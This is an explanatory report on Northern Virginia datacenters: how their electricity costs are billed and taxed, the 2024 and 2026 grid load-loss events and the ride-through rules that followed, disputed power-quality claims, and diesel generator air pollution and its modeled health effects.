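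Many datacenter companies buy renewable power elsewhere on PJM's grid to offset their use, but JLARC couldn't quantify how much. The clean energy law's renewable power requirements don't apply to cooperatives, which makes the law less effective than it looks. In Loudoun, NOVEC, a cooperative, can therefore supply a datacenter without meeting the requirements that apply to Dominion across the road, though the same physical grid serves both sides.

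### The large-user rate class

A utility sorts its customers into classes and sets rates so that each class pays about what it costs to serve. Until recently, Dominion put datacenters in the same class as factories and other large users. In 2024, JLARC suggested a separate class for datacenters as a first step toward assigning them more of the cost of new plants and lines, which would help protect other customers from that cost. It also suggested contracts with minimum payments, in case a utility built for datacenters that never opened or soon closed.

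In November 2025 the SCC created a class for customers of 25 MW or more. These customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60% of the generation capacity, according to a policy brief for George Mason University (Medsker and Virmani, 2026).

A company that reserves 100 MW but draws only 40 MW would pay transmission and distribution charges as if it drew 85 MW, and generation charges as if it drew 60 MW. The rule makes it expensive to reserve power speculatively, and it protects other customers if a datacenter opens late, uses less than expected or closes.

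Other customers are only partly protected. Utilities recover the cost of plants and lines over 20 to 40 years, so if a customer leaves after 14 years, others could still have to pay part of that cost. The minimum charge for generation also covers only 60% of reserved capacity. Cooperatives set their own terms, and JLARC found that NOVEC and the other cooperatives it studied already treated datacenters as a separate group and charged them directly for new substations.

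In July 2026, the SCC went further and ordered Dominion to charge large customers directly for some of the substations and transmission lines built for them, as DiGangi (2026) reports in *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers*. The ruling covers equipment close to the customer. The commission said it might later consider whether to extend the policy to lines farther upstream, which would include more of the regional network.

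### The 2026 electricity tax

Virginia also began taxing datacenters' electricity use on July 1, 2026, at $0.011 per kilowatt-hour. The tax is due to end on June 30, 2028. Legislators adopted it in the state budget and kept the sales tax exemption on datacenter equipment. If collections exceed $600 million in a year, the state refunds the excess in proportion to what each company paid.

At $0.011 per kilowatt-hour, the $600 million cap corresponds to about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours (54.5 TWh). Spread over a year, this is an average load of about 6.2 GW. A datacenter with a steady load of 100 MW would owe about $9.6 million a year.

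Datacenters will probably reach the cap soon. Their 2025 peak in the Dominion zone was 5.6 GW, and PJM forecasts 7.1 GW for the summer of 2026 and 8.9 GW for 2027. Average load is lower than peak load, but datacenters run fairly steadily, and these figures exclude those outside the zone. The budget estimate of $1.2 billion over two years is twice the annual cap, so budget writers seem to expect datacenters to reach it in both years.

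Once datacenters' average demand exceeds 6.2 GW, the tax is capped, so further growth brings in no more revenue and the effective rate falls. At an average of 8 GW, the rate would be about $0.0086 per kilowatt-hour. Even at the cap, the tax would recover only about a third of the annual value of the sales tax exemption, which was at least $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025. The revenue goes to the state, not the utilities, so it doesn't directly lower electricity bills.

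### Whether other customers pay for datacenters

JLARC and E3 found that datacenters were paying their full cost of service in 2024, and E3 called any past shift of costs to other customers minimal. E3 independently calculated each customer class's share of costs and compared it with Dominion's allocation. Both assigned 26% of generation costs to the class that includes most datacenters. E3 calculated that this class should pay 18% of transmission costs and households 53%, while Dominion assigned them 16% and 55%.

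The small difference in transmission costs favors datacenters. For generation costs, the advocacy group Clean Virginia argues in *The Path to Affordable Power* (2026) that Dominion's method shifts too much to households and should change.

This dispute is partly about what causes the cost of a power plant. Households use a lot of electricity on cold mornings and hot afternoons, while datacenters use a steady amount all year. Households therefore pay more if a utility allocates the cost by each class's use at peak hours, and datacenters pay more if it allocates it by total use over the year. A utility builds plants to meet the peak, which supports the first method, but it chooses expensive, efficient ones when it expects to run them all year, which supports the second. The choice shifts a lot of the cost between households and datacenters, and no calculation can settle which method is fairer.

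Growth can raise everyone's rates even if costs are divided fairly. Suppose a utility's existing customers use 100 million megawatt-hours a year, which cost $50 each to supply. Datacenters then add 50 million, which cost $80 each because they require new plants and lines. The average cost rises to $60. If everyone pays the average, the datacenters pay their full share by the usual standard. But the existing customers pay $1 billion a year more than before, and the datacenters pay $1 billion less than their new supply costs.

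JLARC found that datacenters now cover the cost of serving them but will raise other customers' bills. The two findings are consistent. In the past, large new customers joined slowly and could use spare capacity, which spread existing costs over more sales and could even lower rates. This benefit lasts only until the spare capacity runs out, and E3 and JLARC expect the cost of new capacity to determine the effect on rates from now on.

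There is already some sign of higher costs. A rate increase added $137 million to Dominion's net income in the third quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to DiGangi. But utilities also raise rates to cover inflation, storm repairs and the replacement of old equipment. Nobody has published a breakdown of this increase, so the $137 million can't be counted as the datacenters' share.

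The new rate class and the July 2026 ruling reduce the risk that households will pay for unused plants and for lines that serve a single customer, but they don't stop average costs from rising. Charging datacenters the full cost of the new plants built for them would prevent that. To do so, regulators would have to decide which plants on a shared grid were built for datacenters.

Wholesale prices are even harder to control. PJM runs auctions that set what power plants are paid to be available when demand is high. The two most recent, for the years beginning in mid-2026 and mid-2027, both ended at the price cap, $329 and $333 per megawatt per day. A utility that bought all its capacity at the higher price would pay about $30 a month for a household that needs 3 kilowatts at the peak. Dominion's customers have some protection because the company owns many of its plants, but cooperatives that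 buy from the market have less.

JLARC points out that limiting datacenters in Virginia would not necessarily lower those prices, because companies that built elsewhere on PJM's grid would buy power in the same market. Loudoun would have fewer transmission towers and substations, but its residents could still pay more for power.

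## The July 2024 loss of load and the dispute over power quality

Datacenters can strain a power grid by suddenly disconnecting as well as by drawing more power. On July 10, 2024, a fault on one transmission line in the Dominion zone led datacenters to disconnect about 1,500 MW of load, roughly 30% of what JLARC estimated for all of Virginia's datacenters that year. A much larger loss followed in July 2026. Engineers have reconstructed both events from grid records. The evidence that datacenters distort the electricity in nearby homes is much weaker. It comes from sensors inside the homes and shows only a correlation.

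### The fault of July 10, 2024

The main account of the 2024 event is *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025 by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the power grid. NERC said only that the event happened on the eastern grid, but PJM lists it among events in the Dominion zone.

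At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Arresters normally carry lightning surges to the ground, but this one's failure left a permanent short circuit on the line. Circuit breakers disconnected the line in 42 milliseconds.

Many faults on overhead lines are brief, such as when a branch touches a wire and falls away, so breakers automatically reconnect a line after a pause to test whether the fault has gone. Breakers tried to reconnect this line three times, first from both ends at once and then twice from each end in turn. The short circuit was still there each time, so the original fault and the attempts caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. In each dip, voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second.

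The datacenters' own equipment, not the utility's, disconnected all of the lost load to protect the servers. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over when the voltage drops. Most types use batteries and return the servers to the grid once the voltage recovers, so the grid loses the load only for a moment. Another type draws on a spinning flywheel while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch it back to the grid by hand.

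Some datacenters also had a control scheme that counted dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three in one minute, it moved the building to backup power and kept it there until someone switched it back. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this the "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. Datacenters probably use it because repeated dips suggest an unreliable supply, and the batteries can't run the servers for long.

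About 1,260 MW dropped off the grid at the third dip, about 16 seconds after the first, and didn't return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to an interaction between the line's reconnection attempts and the counting scheme, both of which worked as designed but hadn't been coordinated with each other.

A sudden loss of load raises both frequency and voltage. Power plants briefly produce more than customers use, and the surplus speeds up their generators, so the frequency rises above the normal 60 hertz (Hz). Voltage rises because less power flows through the lines while the capacitor banks that utilities switch on to support voltage under heavy load are still connected.

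Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and settled in about four minutes. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks to lower it. NERC concluded that neither rise threatened the grid and that the datacenters' return caused no significant problems, but it warned that a large block of load could cause trouble if it returned too quickly.

### The larger loss of July 22, 2026

PJM reports another loss of about 1,500 MW in the Dominion zone on February 17, 2025. The loss on July 22, 2026 was about 3,800 MW, the largest in PJM's history. According to preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a wire pulled out of its connector on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the connection overheat. The breakers again worked correctly and tried several times to reconnect the line.

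| | July 10, 2024 (NERC) | July 22, 2026 (Wharton) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the fault | Failed lightning arrester | Wire pulled out of its connector |
| Load lost | about 1,500 MW | about 3,800 MW |
| Timing of the loss | Mostly at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first | 2,970 MW after 24 seconds, 1,099 MW about a minute later |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return of the load | Most of it after several hours | Within 30 minutes |

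The two waves in 2026 add up to more than the net loss, perhaps because some load returned before the second wave. Load in the Dominion zone fell from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW, or 22%. PJM ordered power plants to reduce output and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes NERC allows.

PJM says the datacenters' sensitivity to voltage is the likely cause. The timing suggests counting schemes may have been involved again, since the line had probably caused four dips by the time the first wave of datacenters disconnected, but neither PJM nor Dominion identified the schemes as the cause. PJM says the first wave's disconnection raised the voltage, which led more datacenters to disconnect. Further dips may also have contributed, since the second wave came ten seconds after the last attempt to reconnect the line.

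### Why a dense cluster makes a routine fault a regional risk

A fault lowers voltage most nearby, and the effect weakens with distance. In most places, a fault on one 230-kilovolt line would disturb only a few very large customers, but around Ashburn it can disturb dozens of datacenters at once. According to Dominion's figures in Wharton, load peaked at 4,248 MW in the Loudoun cluster and 2,186 MW in the Prince William cluster. The Loudoun figure is far above the 2,500 MW implied by JLARC's 2024 estimate. Both clusters lost load on July 22.

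The datacenters also tend to respond in the same way. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, writes in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that companies copied the same designs from campus to campus, so thousands of protective devices with nearly identical settings can act together. Each company has good reason to keep its settings cautious, because switching to batteries costs almost nothing and interrupting a server can be very expensive. When many companies do this, it causes problems for the grid.

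Grid planners have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant, which lowers frequency, but NERC notes that they haven't prepared for load losses of this size. The problem extends beyond Virginia and AI. A notice from NERC (2026) describes a review of similar drops at cryptocurrency mines.

In August 2026, PJM reported no significant reliability impacts from the July event. But in November, when it asked federal regulators to approve new rules, it said such events had "posed serious threats" to the grid. The later statement is about what could have happened rather than what did, though PJM also had a reason to stress the danger when it was seeking approval.

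The frequency rose only slightly, to a peak of 60.092 Hz, and PJM's draft rules would require datacenters to run normally at up to 61.2 Hz. The rise in voltage is more worrying because it can set off further disconnections. If the same proportion of datacenter load disconnected in 2030, the Dominion zone would lose more than 7,000 MW under PJM's forecast. This estimate may be too high because many of the new datacenters will be farther from Ashburn, and one fault might not affect them all.

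### New rules for staying connected

Voltage ride-through is the ability to stay connected while the voltage is briefly too low or too high. Dominion Energy's *Facility Interconnection Requirements* (2026) requires large datacenter customers to design their protective equipment with ride-through in mind. The equipment must handle at least six reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, according to *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026), which closely matches the July 2024 sequence. The current version took effect in April 2026 and covers requests for new or changed connections, so it probably has little effect on existing buildings.

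A September draft from PJM (2026) sets minimum times for datacenters of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time the datacenter must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

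The July 2024 dips were in the lowest range but lasted at most 0.066 seconds, so the draft would have required the larger datacenters to stay connected through each one. During a dip that deep, the servers could run on batteries, but the datacenter would have to return to at least 90% of its earlier load within two seconds of the voltage recovering.

The draft also bars schemes that disconnect a datacenter solely because of the number of dips, unless equipment limits make such a scheme necessary. In that case, the scheme must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds. The 2024 fault caused six dips in 82 seconds.

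PJM (2026) filed its proposal with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission on November 16 and asked for it to take effect on January 16, 2027. Existing datacenters would have a year to comply. According to Egan and Choi, Texas, by contrast, exempted datacenters that were already operating or had approval to connect by November 14, 2025. A similar exemption in Virginia would cover most of the buildings that have caused the problem.

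One year may be too short for some of them. Savalia writes that some existing equipment can't ride through these faults and that some design changes would take several years. According to its draft, PJM is considering extensions.

National ride-through rules will take longer. In July 2026 the federal commission ordered NERC to submit its first standards for datacenters and similar loads by the end of the year. NERC submitted them in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). They cover connection requirements and the data planners need. PJM expects NERC to add minimum ride-through requirements in 2027.

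Utilities could also change how their lines reconnect after a fault. NERC advised them to consider the possible loss of load when they set the reconnection sequence, and Savalia wants them to publish the sequence so that datacenter engineers can plan for it. Fewer attempts to reconnect would mean fewer voltage dips, but more lines would stay out of service after faults that clear by themselves.

### The claim that datacenters distort household power

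The voltage at a household outlet should rise and fall in a smooth wave 60 times a second. Some electronic equipment draws current in uneven pulses, which adds smaller waves at multiples of 60 Hz, called harmonics. Strong harmonics can overheat motors and transformers and shorten the life of appliances. Engineers measure them as total harmonic distortion (THD):

THD = √(V₂² + V₃² + V₄² + …) ÷ V₁

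V₁ is the strength of the 60 Hz wave, V₂ and V₃ are the strengths of the harmonics at 120 Hz and 180 Hz, and so on. For example, if V₁ is 120 volts and the only harmonics measure 8 and 6 volts, the square root is 10 volts and the THD is 8.3%.

In December 2024, Bloomberg News published an analysis of data from Whisker Labs, whose Ting sensors plug into household outlets. The research firm DC Byte worked on it with Bloomberg. The analysis used about 770,000 sensors and covered February to October 2024, according to heise online's *AI energy hunger*. It treated total harmonic distortion (THD) above 8% as a sign of poor power quality.

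In the average county, about 1.7% of sensors had at least one monthly reading above 8%, according to CleanTechnica. The share was four times as high in Loudoun, at about 7%. In Prince William, it was about 6% of 1,100 sensors, or roughly 66 homes.

Bloomberg also found that more than half of the homes with the worst distortion were within 20 miles of significant datacenter activity. Data Center Dynamics describes this as a strong link. But datacenters tend to be near cities, where many people live, so the figure means little unless we know what share of all monitored homes were within 20 miles. Harmonics also generally weaken as they pass through lines and transformers, which makes 20 miles a large distance. A better test would look at homes on circuits that share a substation with a datacenter.

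Dominion says it hasn't seen the distortion levels that Whisker Labs reported and that its measurements are within industry standards, according to Tom's Hardware. It acknowledged a few cases of higher distortion, which it blamed mostly on unusual grid configurations or problems with new equipment. It said such cases are often fixed immediately. Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago area's utility, objected that Whisker Labs' sensors are inside homes and don't directly measure harmonics on the grid. It said its data contradicted Whisker Labs' data but declined to share its data with Bloomberg.

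The objection about the sensors' location is serious. A home's own electronics, rooftop solar equipment or car charger can distort the voltage at its outlets, and so can a neighbor's. Loudoun is one of the richest counties in the country, so its homes may have more of this equipment than average. The county comparison can't separate the effects of this equipment from those of datacenters.

IEEE 519, the main engineering standard for harmonics, sets the same 8% limit for household voltages, but the limit applies where the utility's system meets the customer's. The standard also requires only 95% of the 10-minute readings in a week to be below the limit. A home could therefore fail Bloomberg's test without the utility breaking the standard.

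The claim is still plausible because datacenters draw most of their power through electronic converters, which can produce harmonics. Dominion itself requires computer models of new connections, partly to study how large loads may affect power quality.

Readings from both sides of household meters, on circuits near datacenters and on similar circuits farther away, would show whether the distortion comes from the grid. If it does, readings from before and after a datacenter opens could help show whether datacenters cause it. So could readings taken during an event like the one in July 2026, when thousands of megawatts of datacenter load left the grid for up to half an hour.

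## Diesel generators and local air pollution

Nearly every datacenter in Loudoun and Prince William keeps diesel generators in case the grid fails. They run mostly for tests, and JLARC found that they produce less than 4% of Northern Virginia's nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. State permits would let them emit more than ten times as much. Estimates of the deaths caused by the generators come from computer models. DEQ, the state agency that issues the permits, began its air sensor project among the datacenters only in 2026.

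### Why datacenters use diesel

A datacenter's batteries can run its servers for only a few minutes. If the grid hasn't recovered by then, generators must power the whole site, including the cooling. Diesel engines start within seconds, and operators can store a day or more of fuel on site, so they don't depend on a gas pipeline. Generators may also run for hours after a brief disturbance, as they did in July 2024 when voltage dips set off the datacenters' protective equipment.

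A diesel engine burns fuel at a high temperature with plenty of air, and the heat makes nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitrogen oxides (NOx). In sunlight, NOx helps form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Some of the NOx also turns into PM2.5, fine particles less than 2.5 micrometers across. The engine emits more of these particles directly as soot. They travel deep into the lungs and raise the risk of heart disease and early death.

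A diesel generator without exhaust treatment emits about 45 times as much NOx per unit of electricity as a gas plant, according to the emission factors in a review, *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026).

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets emission limits for new engines in tiers. For a large generator, Tier 2 allows 6.4 grams of NOx and unburned fuel vapor per kilowatt-hour, most of it NOx, and 0.20 grams of particles. Tier 4 allows 0.67 grams of NOx and 0.03 grams of particles. To meet the Tier 4 limits, manufacturers typically add a catalyst that uses injected urea to break down NOx, and often a particle filter. The catalyst works only when the exhaust is hot, so a Tier 4 engine probably cuts pollution much less in a short test than in a long outage. JLARC found that nearly all of Virginia's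 datacenters use Tier 2 engines.

### Limits on hours and yearly tons

DEQ's permits restrict when a site's generators can run, for how long, and how much they can emit in a year. Tier 2 engines can run only in emergencies and for maintenance tests. The tests last 15 or 30 minutes, and the permits don't allow them when commuter traffic is already polluting the air, according to The BayNet.

The yearly limit usually falls just below a legal threshold. According to the consulting firm ALL4 (2026), a site that could emit 100 tons or more of a major pollutant in a year generally needs a stricter federal permit, called Title V. Developers can avoid this requirement by accepting a lower limit. Google applied to emit 99 tons of NOx a year at a planned campus in Botetourt County, and the developer AVAIO applied to emit 96 tons at one in Appomattox County, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers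 raced to beat Virginia's new clean air law*. Only one of the roughly 90 Loudoun permits in Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026) is a Title V permit.

Each site can therefore stay below the threshold while a cluster of them together exceeds it many times over. Four conservation groups object that these smaller permits don't require a robust review or a public hearing (Beall, Bolthouse and colleagues, in *Data Center Siting & Transparency*). JLARC noted that DEQ has the authority to add protections, but it would first have to find local harm.

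A yearly limit on tons of emissions also limits how many hours a site can run its generators. For example, 60 Tier 2 generators of 2.5 MW each, all running at full power, would emit about one ton of NOx an hour and reach a 95-ton limit in less than four days.

In June 2025, the substation supplying a Microsoft campus in Leesburg failed, and 62 generators ran for seven days. They exceeded the site's yearly limits on fuel and several pollutants, according to environmental activist Erin Brockovich's summary of the state's order. Microsoft argued that DEQ had used worst-case emission rates, and then tested the exhaust itself. The new figures were more accurate but still showed violations. The company agreed to pay about $2.5 million (Perez, *Microsoft Ordered to Pay $2.5M for Leesburg Data Center Pollution*, 2026), of which $2.4 million will go to an environmental project in Loudoun (CBS News,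 *Virginia fines a Microsoft data center for emissions violations*, 2026).

### How many generators there are

DEQ told the *Chesapeake Bay Journal* that it had issued permits for 5,447 datacenter generators in Loudoun alone, with a capacity of more than 13.6 GW, The BayNet reported. Statewide, Beall and colleagues counted more than 13,000 permitted generators in DEQ's records from June 2026. A January column in Blue Virginia (2026), a political blog, put Northern Virginia's total at just over 4,000 generators, with 11 GW of capacity. Both figures are lower than DEQ's for Loudoun alone, probably because the column used older records.

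These figures count permits, which companies need before they install an engine, so some of the engines may not be installed yet. Loudoun's 13.6 GW of permitted capacity is more than three times the 4.248 GW that its datacenter cluster drew at its recent peak. Operators install spare engines in case some fail, and some of the permits cover buildings that are unfinished or partly empty. The generators couldn't all run at full power in an outage, because the buildings wouldn't use that much electricity.

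### Emissions in a normal year

JLARC used DEQ's emission records, not air samples, to estimate that datacenter generators produced less than 4% of the region's NOx and 0.1% or less of its carbon monoxide and particles. Most operators told JLARC that each site had had no more than two minor outages in two years, nearly all lasting only a few hours. Maintenance often takes 10 to 20 hours a year per generator. Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, cited JLARC's finding in reply to reports about health risks, according to Axios' *New reports raise pollution questions about Virginia data centers*.

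JLARC also estimated that the generators would emit 9,000 tons of NOx a year if every site reached its permitted limit, about half of what all sources in Northern Virginia typically emit, as quoted in Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators*. Actual emissions in 2023 were about 7% of the permitted amount, or about 630 tons. That is about 3.5% of the regional total, consistent with JLARC's finding of less than 4%.

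Researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) used the same kind of records to map emissions from 138 datacenters in Northern Virginia, but their findings were more worrying. NOx emissions rose 111% between 2015 and 2023, and particle emissions rose 139%, according to VCU News' *Northern Virginia data center air pollution rivals power plant emissions*. By their count, datacenters produced 11% of the NOx from the region's point sources (stationary sites such as power plants).

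VCU's 11% is higher than JLARC's 4% because JLARC's total also includes cars and trucks, which emit far more than datacenters. JLARC's figure is the better guide to air quality across the region, but VCU's is more useful to a regulator deciding which permits to tighten, since DEQ can't set yearly emissions limits for highway traffic.

*Localized Air Pollution Impacts from Data Centers in Northern Virginia* (Pitt, Suen and Plisko, 2026), a VCU study, found that exposure near some clusters matched or exceeded exposure near Dominion's Possum Point power station. The ten most affected neighborhoods were in Loudoun and Prince William. Exposure tended to be higher where incomes and education levels were lower, but it didn't correlate with race. The researchers estimated exposure from emission records and didn't sample the air in any neighborhood.

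The university's article states that most datacenters run their generators about 5% of the time, which would be 438 hours a year. This is probably a mistake, and the 5% is more likely the share of permitted emissions that a typical site produces. Some sites emit 30% or more of what their permits allow, so a regional average is a poor guide to pollution on the worst-affected street.

The American Lung Association (2026) warns that clusters of generators in Northern Virginia can rival small power plants in emissions. That comparison uses the emissions the sites' permits allow, not what the sites usually emit.

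### From tons to deaths

The most detailed estimate of the health effects comes from Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, a separate paper from the study of peak water use. They used COBRA, a free EPA model that estimates how a change in emissions affects health in each county. Their calculation has five steps:

1. **Add up the permits.** At the end of 2024, the generators' yearly limits came to about 13,000 tons of NOx, 1,400 tons of volatile organic compounds, 600 tons of PM2.5 and 50 tons of sulfur dioxide.
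2. **Assume a share.** The researchers assumed that sites emit 10% of what their permits allow. This is higher than the 7% reported for 2023, to leave room for more use in the future.
3. **Spread the pollution.** COBRA contains a table of how much a ton emitted in one place changes the air in every county. It includes the particles and ozone that form from other gases on the way.
4. **Convert concentrations to deaths.** For PM2.5, the model uses results from long-term studies that compare death rates in places with cleaner and dirtier air.
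5. **Assign a cost.** The model puts a dollar value on each death and illness and adds them up.

The formula for deaths in the fourth step is:

extra deaths = usual deaths × (1 − e^(−β × ΔC))

ΔC is the rise in PM2.5 in micrograms per cubic meter (µg/m³), and β is the strength of its effect on deaths. Han and colleagues used a β of 0.00639 for a low estimate and 0.01133 for a high one, so a rise of 1 µg/m³ increases deaths by roughly 0.6% or 1.1%. In a region of millions of people with 40,000 deaths a year, a rise of 0.05 µg/m³ would add about 13 deaths a year by the low estimate and 23 by the high one.

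Han and colleagues estimated that if the generators emitted 10% of what their permits allow, the pollution would cause 13 to 19 deaths and 14,000 cases of asthma symptoms across the United States each year, at a cost of $220 million to $300 million. That is about $16 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value they assign to a life.

The results are nearly proportional to emissions, so they are easy to rescale. The table uses the share of permitted emissions in the 2023 records and the low end of the 4% to 7% range that the VCU researchers reported.

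| Share of permitted emissions | Deaths per year | Health cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (low end of the VCU range) | 5 to 8 | $90 million to $120 million |
| 7% (Virginia's datacenters in 2023) | 9 to 13 | $150 million to $210 million |
| 10% (Han and colleagues' assumption) | 13 to 19 | $220 million to $300 million |
| 100% (every site at its limit) | 130 to 190 | $2.2 billion to $3.0 billion |

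The 7% row may still be a little high, because the 2023 share applied to the permits of that time and the permitted total has grown since. If the generators emitted about 630 tons of NOx, that would be about 5% of the 13,000 tons that Han and colleagues started from. The highest row would require a regional outage lasting many days, which hasn't happened.

The range from 13 to 19 covers only COBRA's high and low settings for health effects. It leaves out errors in how COBRA, a screening tool that simplifies weather and chemistry, estimates the spread of pollution. The model's background emissions also reflect rules in force in 2018. Han and colleagues say nobody should use their results to support or oppose a particular project.

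The model also treats PM2.5 as harmful at any level, as the EPA has. If particles did no harm below some level, much of the estimate for Northern Virginia would disappear, because its air already meets the federal standard. Han and colleagues note that the World Health Organization recommends a limit of 5 µg/m³, while the federal standard is 9.

Much of the modeled harm falls outside the host counties because wind carries the pollution east toward more densely populated places and fine particles take time to form. The cost per household is about $30 a year in Loudoun, $47 in Montgomery County, Maryland, and $100 in the city of Fairfax. But COBRA calculates only county averages, so it can't estimate the exposure of people who live across the street from a row of generators.

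The Washington Post also concluded from an analysis of state permits in 2026 that the generators could worsen breathing problems and contribute to early deaths even if they rarely run, according to Axios. Han and colleagues also started from permits, so the Post's analysis isn't independent evidence that the air has worsened. Axios notes that neither the Post nor the Lung Association said Virginia's datacenters were causing widespread environmental harm.

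Power plants that supply datacenters probably do much more harm than the datacenters' diesel generators. Han and colleagues attributed 32 deaths nationwide in 2023 to the generators and 401 to the power plants. Several of the most affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants generate some of the power that Virginia uses. Replacing the generators with batteries would help people nearby but would not prevent the deaths attributed to power plants.

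### What the monitors have measured

According to Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Assessment* (2026), the agency's permanent monitors measured average PM2.5 in Loudoun at 6.4 µg/m³ in 2022, 8.2 in 2023 and 6.4 in 2024, all below the federal limit of 9. The report attributes the higher 2023 average largely to smoke from Canadian wildfires. Average ozone readings for 2022 to 2024 also met the federal standard, although the region is still legally classified as violating it.

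These readings are good evidence that Loudoun's air is fairly clean overall. They can't confirm or rule out the modeled deaths, because the modeled effect is far smaller than the year-to-year variation. The permanent monitors also miss local effects, as JLARC noted.

DEQ is now trying to fill this gap with an EPA grant. According to its *Data Center Air Monitoring Project*, DEQ is placing seven sensors around Data Center Alley to measure PM2.5, carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide, and will move them periodically to cover more ground. It will then do the same in Prince William. If the sensors detect high levels, DEQ will bring in a mobile station of the kind it uses to check compliance with federal standards, and decide whether the area needs permanent monitors.

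Seven sensors can cover only a few sites at once. Generator tests are short, so a sensor has to be downwind at the right time. To link a spike to a datacenter, researchers would also need to know when its generators ran, which isn't public. Stephen Fong, a VCU engineering professor, told VCU News that even how often the generators run isn't publicly known. He wants continuous monitoring at Discovery Elementary School in Ashburn. The school is within half a mile of 11 datacenters, which have up to 264 generators between them, according to All Virginia News' *Report raises air-quality questions for Ashburn school ringed by 11 data centers* (2026). Fong calculates that one generator at full power pollutes more than 100 large trucks do, but the children's exposure also depends on the wind and on how many generators run at once.

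### Planned outages and federal orders

Generators ran mainly for tests in the years that JLARC studied, but several changes since then could make them run longer.

Utilities sometimes have to switch off a power line to repair it or connect a new one, and Loudoun needs many new lines. In late 2025 Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) proposed letting Tier 2 generators run during these planned outages, which could last days or weeks, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council (2025). A lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center told Inside Climate News that DEQ was trying to "shoehorn" planned outages into its definition of an emergency. She said the agency should change the regulation through a formal process with public comment.

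DEQ now lists guidance on planned outages among its permit documents. According to the National Law Review, such guidance doesn't have the force of regulation but shows how the agency intends to enforce its rules. During a planned outage, a datacenter with no other power supply would have to run diesel generators, shut down or move its work elsewhere. Environmental groups would prefer that it install batteries or cleaner engines.

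Federal emergency orders are the second change. During a severe winter storm in January 2026, the US Department of Energy let grid operators call on datacenters' generators to relieve the grid. The department had identified more than 35 GW of backup power at datacenters and industrial sites across the country, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*. By late summer, it had given PJM this authority at least six times that year, with permission to exceed permit limits, Oil & Gas Watch reported. The generators didn't necessarily run each time, and the number of hours they ran under these orders isn't public.

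If Loudoun's datacenters ran on Tier 2 diesel generators for 24 hours at their peak load of 4,248 MW, they would emit up to about 700 tons of NOx, roughly what all of Northern Virginia's datacenter generators emit in a normal year. In winter, little of that NOx would turn into ozone, but people nearby would breathe about a year's worth of exhaust in a day.

For permit applications received on or after July 1, 2026, DEQ expects datacenter generators to have exhaust controls equivalent to Tier 4, a stricter standard. Oil & Gas Watch reports that developers filed 19 applications in the spring, before the deadline, for 2.8 GW of generators that can follow the old standard. It estimates that the new standard would have cut these generators' NOx by more than half and their carbon monoxide by 90%.

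The cleaner engines may also run outside emergencies, which could cancel some of the benefit. An engine that emits half as much NOx per hour emits the same total if it runs twice as long. The rule also leaves in place the thousands of Tier 2 engines already installed.

### Gas turbines on site

The third change is that some datacenters may generate their own power instead of waiting for the grid. Vantage, a company that leases datacenters to large tenants, has done this at its VA2 site in Sterling, in eastern Loudoun. Eight gas turbines totaling 132 MW have been the site's main power supply since April 2024, and 42 diesel engines provide backup or help restart the turbines. In July 2026, VA2 was the only datacenter in Virginia that powered itself, according to SEJ's *Emails Show Virginia Regulators Downplayed Data Center Health Concerns* (2026), which summarizes a Politico investigation.

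The turbines have catalysts that remove most of the NOx, but they run all year. DEQ's figures for 2025 show how different this is from backup power:

| Source at VA2 | NOx, 2025 | PM2.5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight gas turbines | 27.0 tons | 38.4 tons |
| Diesel generators | 17.7 tons | 0.5 tons |
| Whole site | 44.7 tons | 38.9 tons |
| Permit limit | 95.0 tons | 56.5 tons |

The site emitted 47% of its permitted NOx and 69% of its permitted PM2.5, compared with about 7% for a typical site with only backup generators. The diesel engines produced 40% of the site's NOx, although they ran only for emergencies and tests.

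The Piedmont Environmental Council paid for a study of the site by EmPower Analytics Group, which modeled VA2 emitting its full permitted amount. The study estimated health damages of $53 million to $99 million a year, according to the council, and 17 to 33 deaths over five years, according to the group's *Clouds of Data and Pollution*.

DEQ objected that the study overstated the emissions and used an air model that EPA had not approved for this purpose. In a comparison at another Virginia site, that model predicted at least five times as much PM2.5 as DEQ's preferred method. Because the comparison covered only one site, it is a reason to treat the study's estimates with caution, but it cannot be used to correct them.

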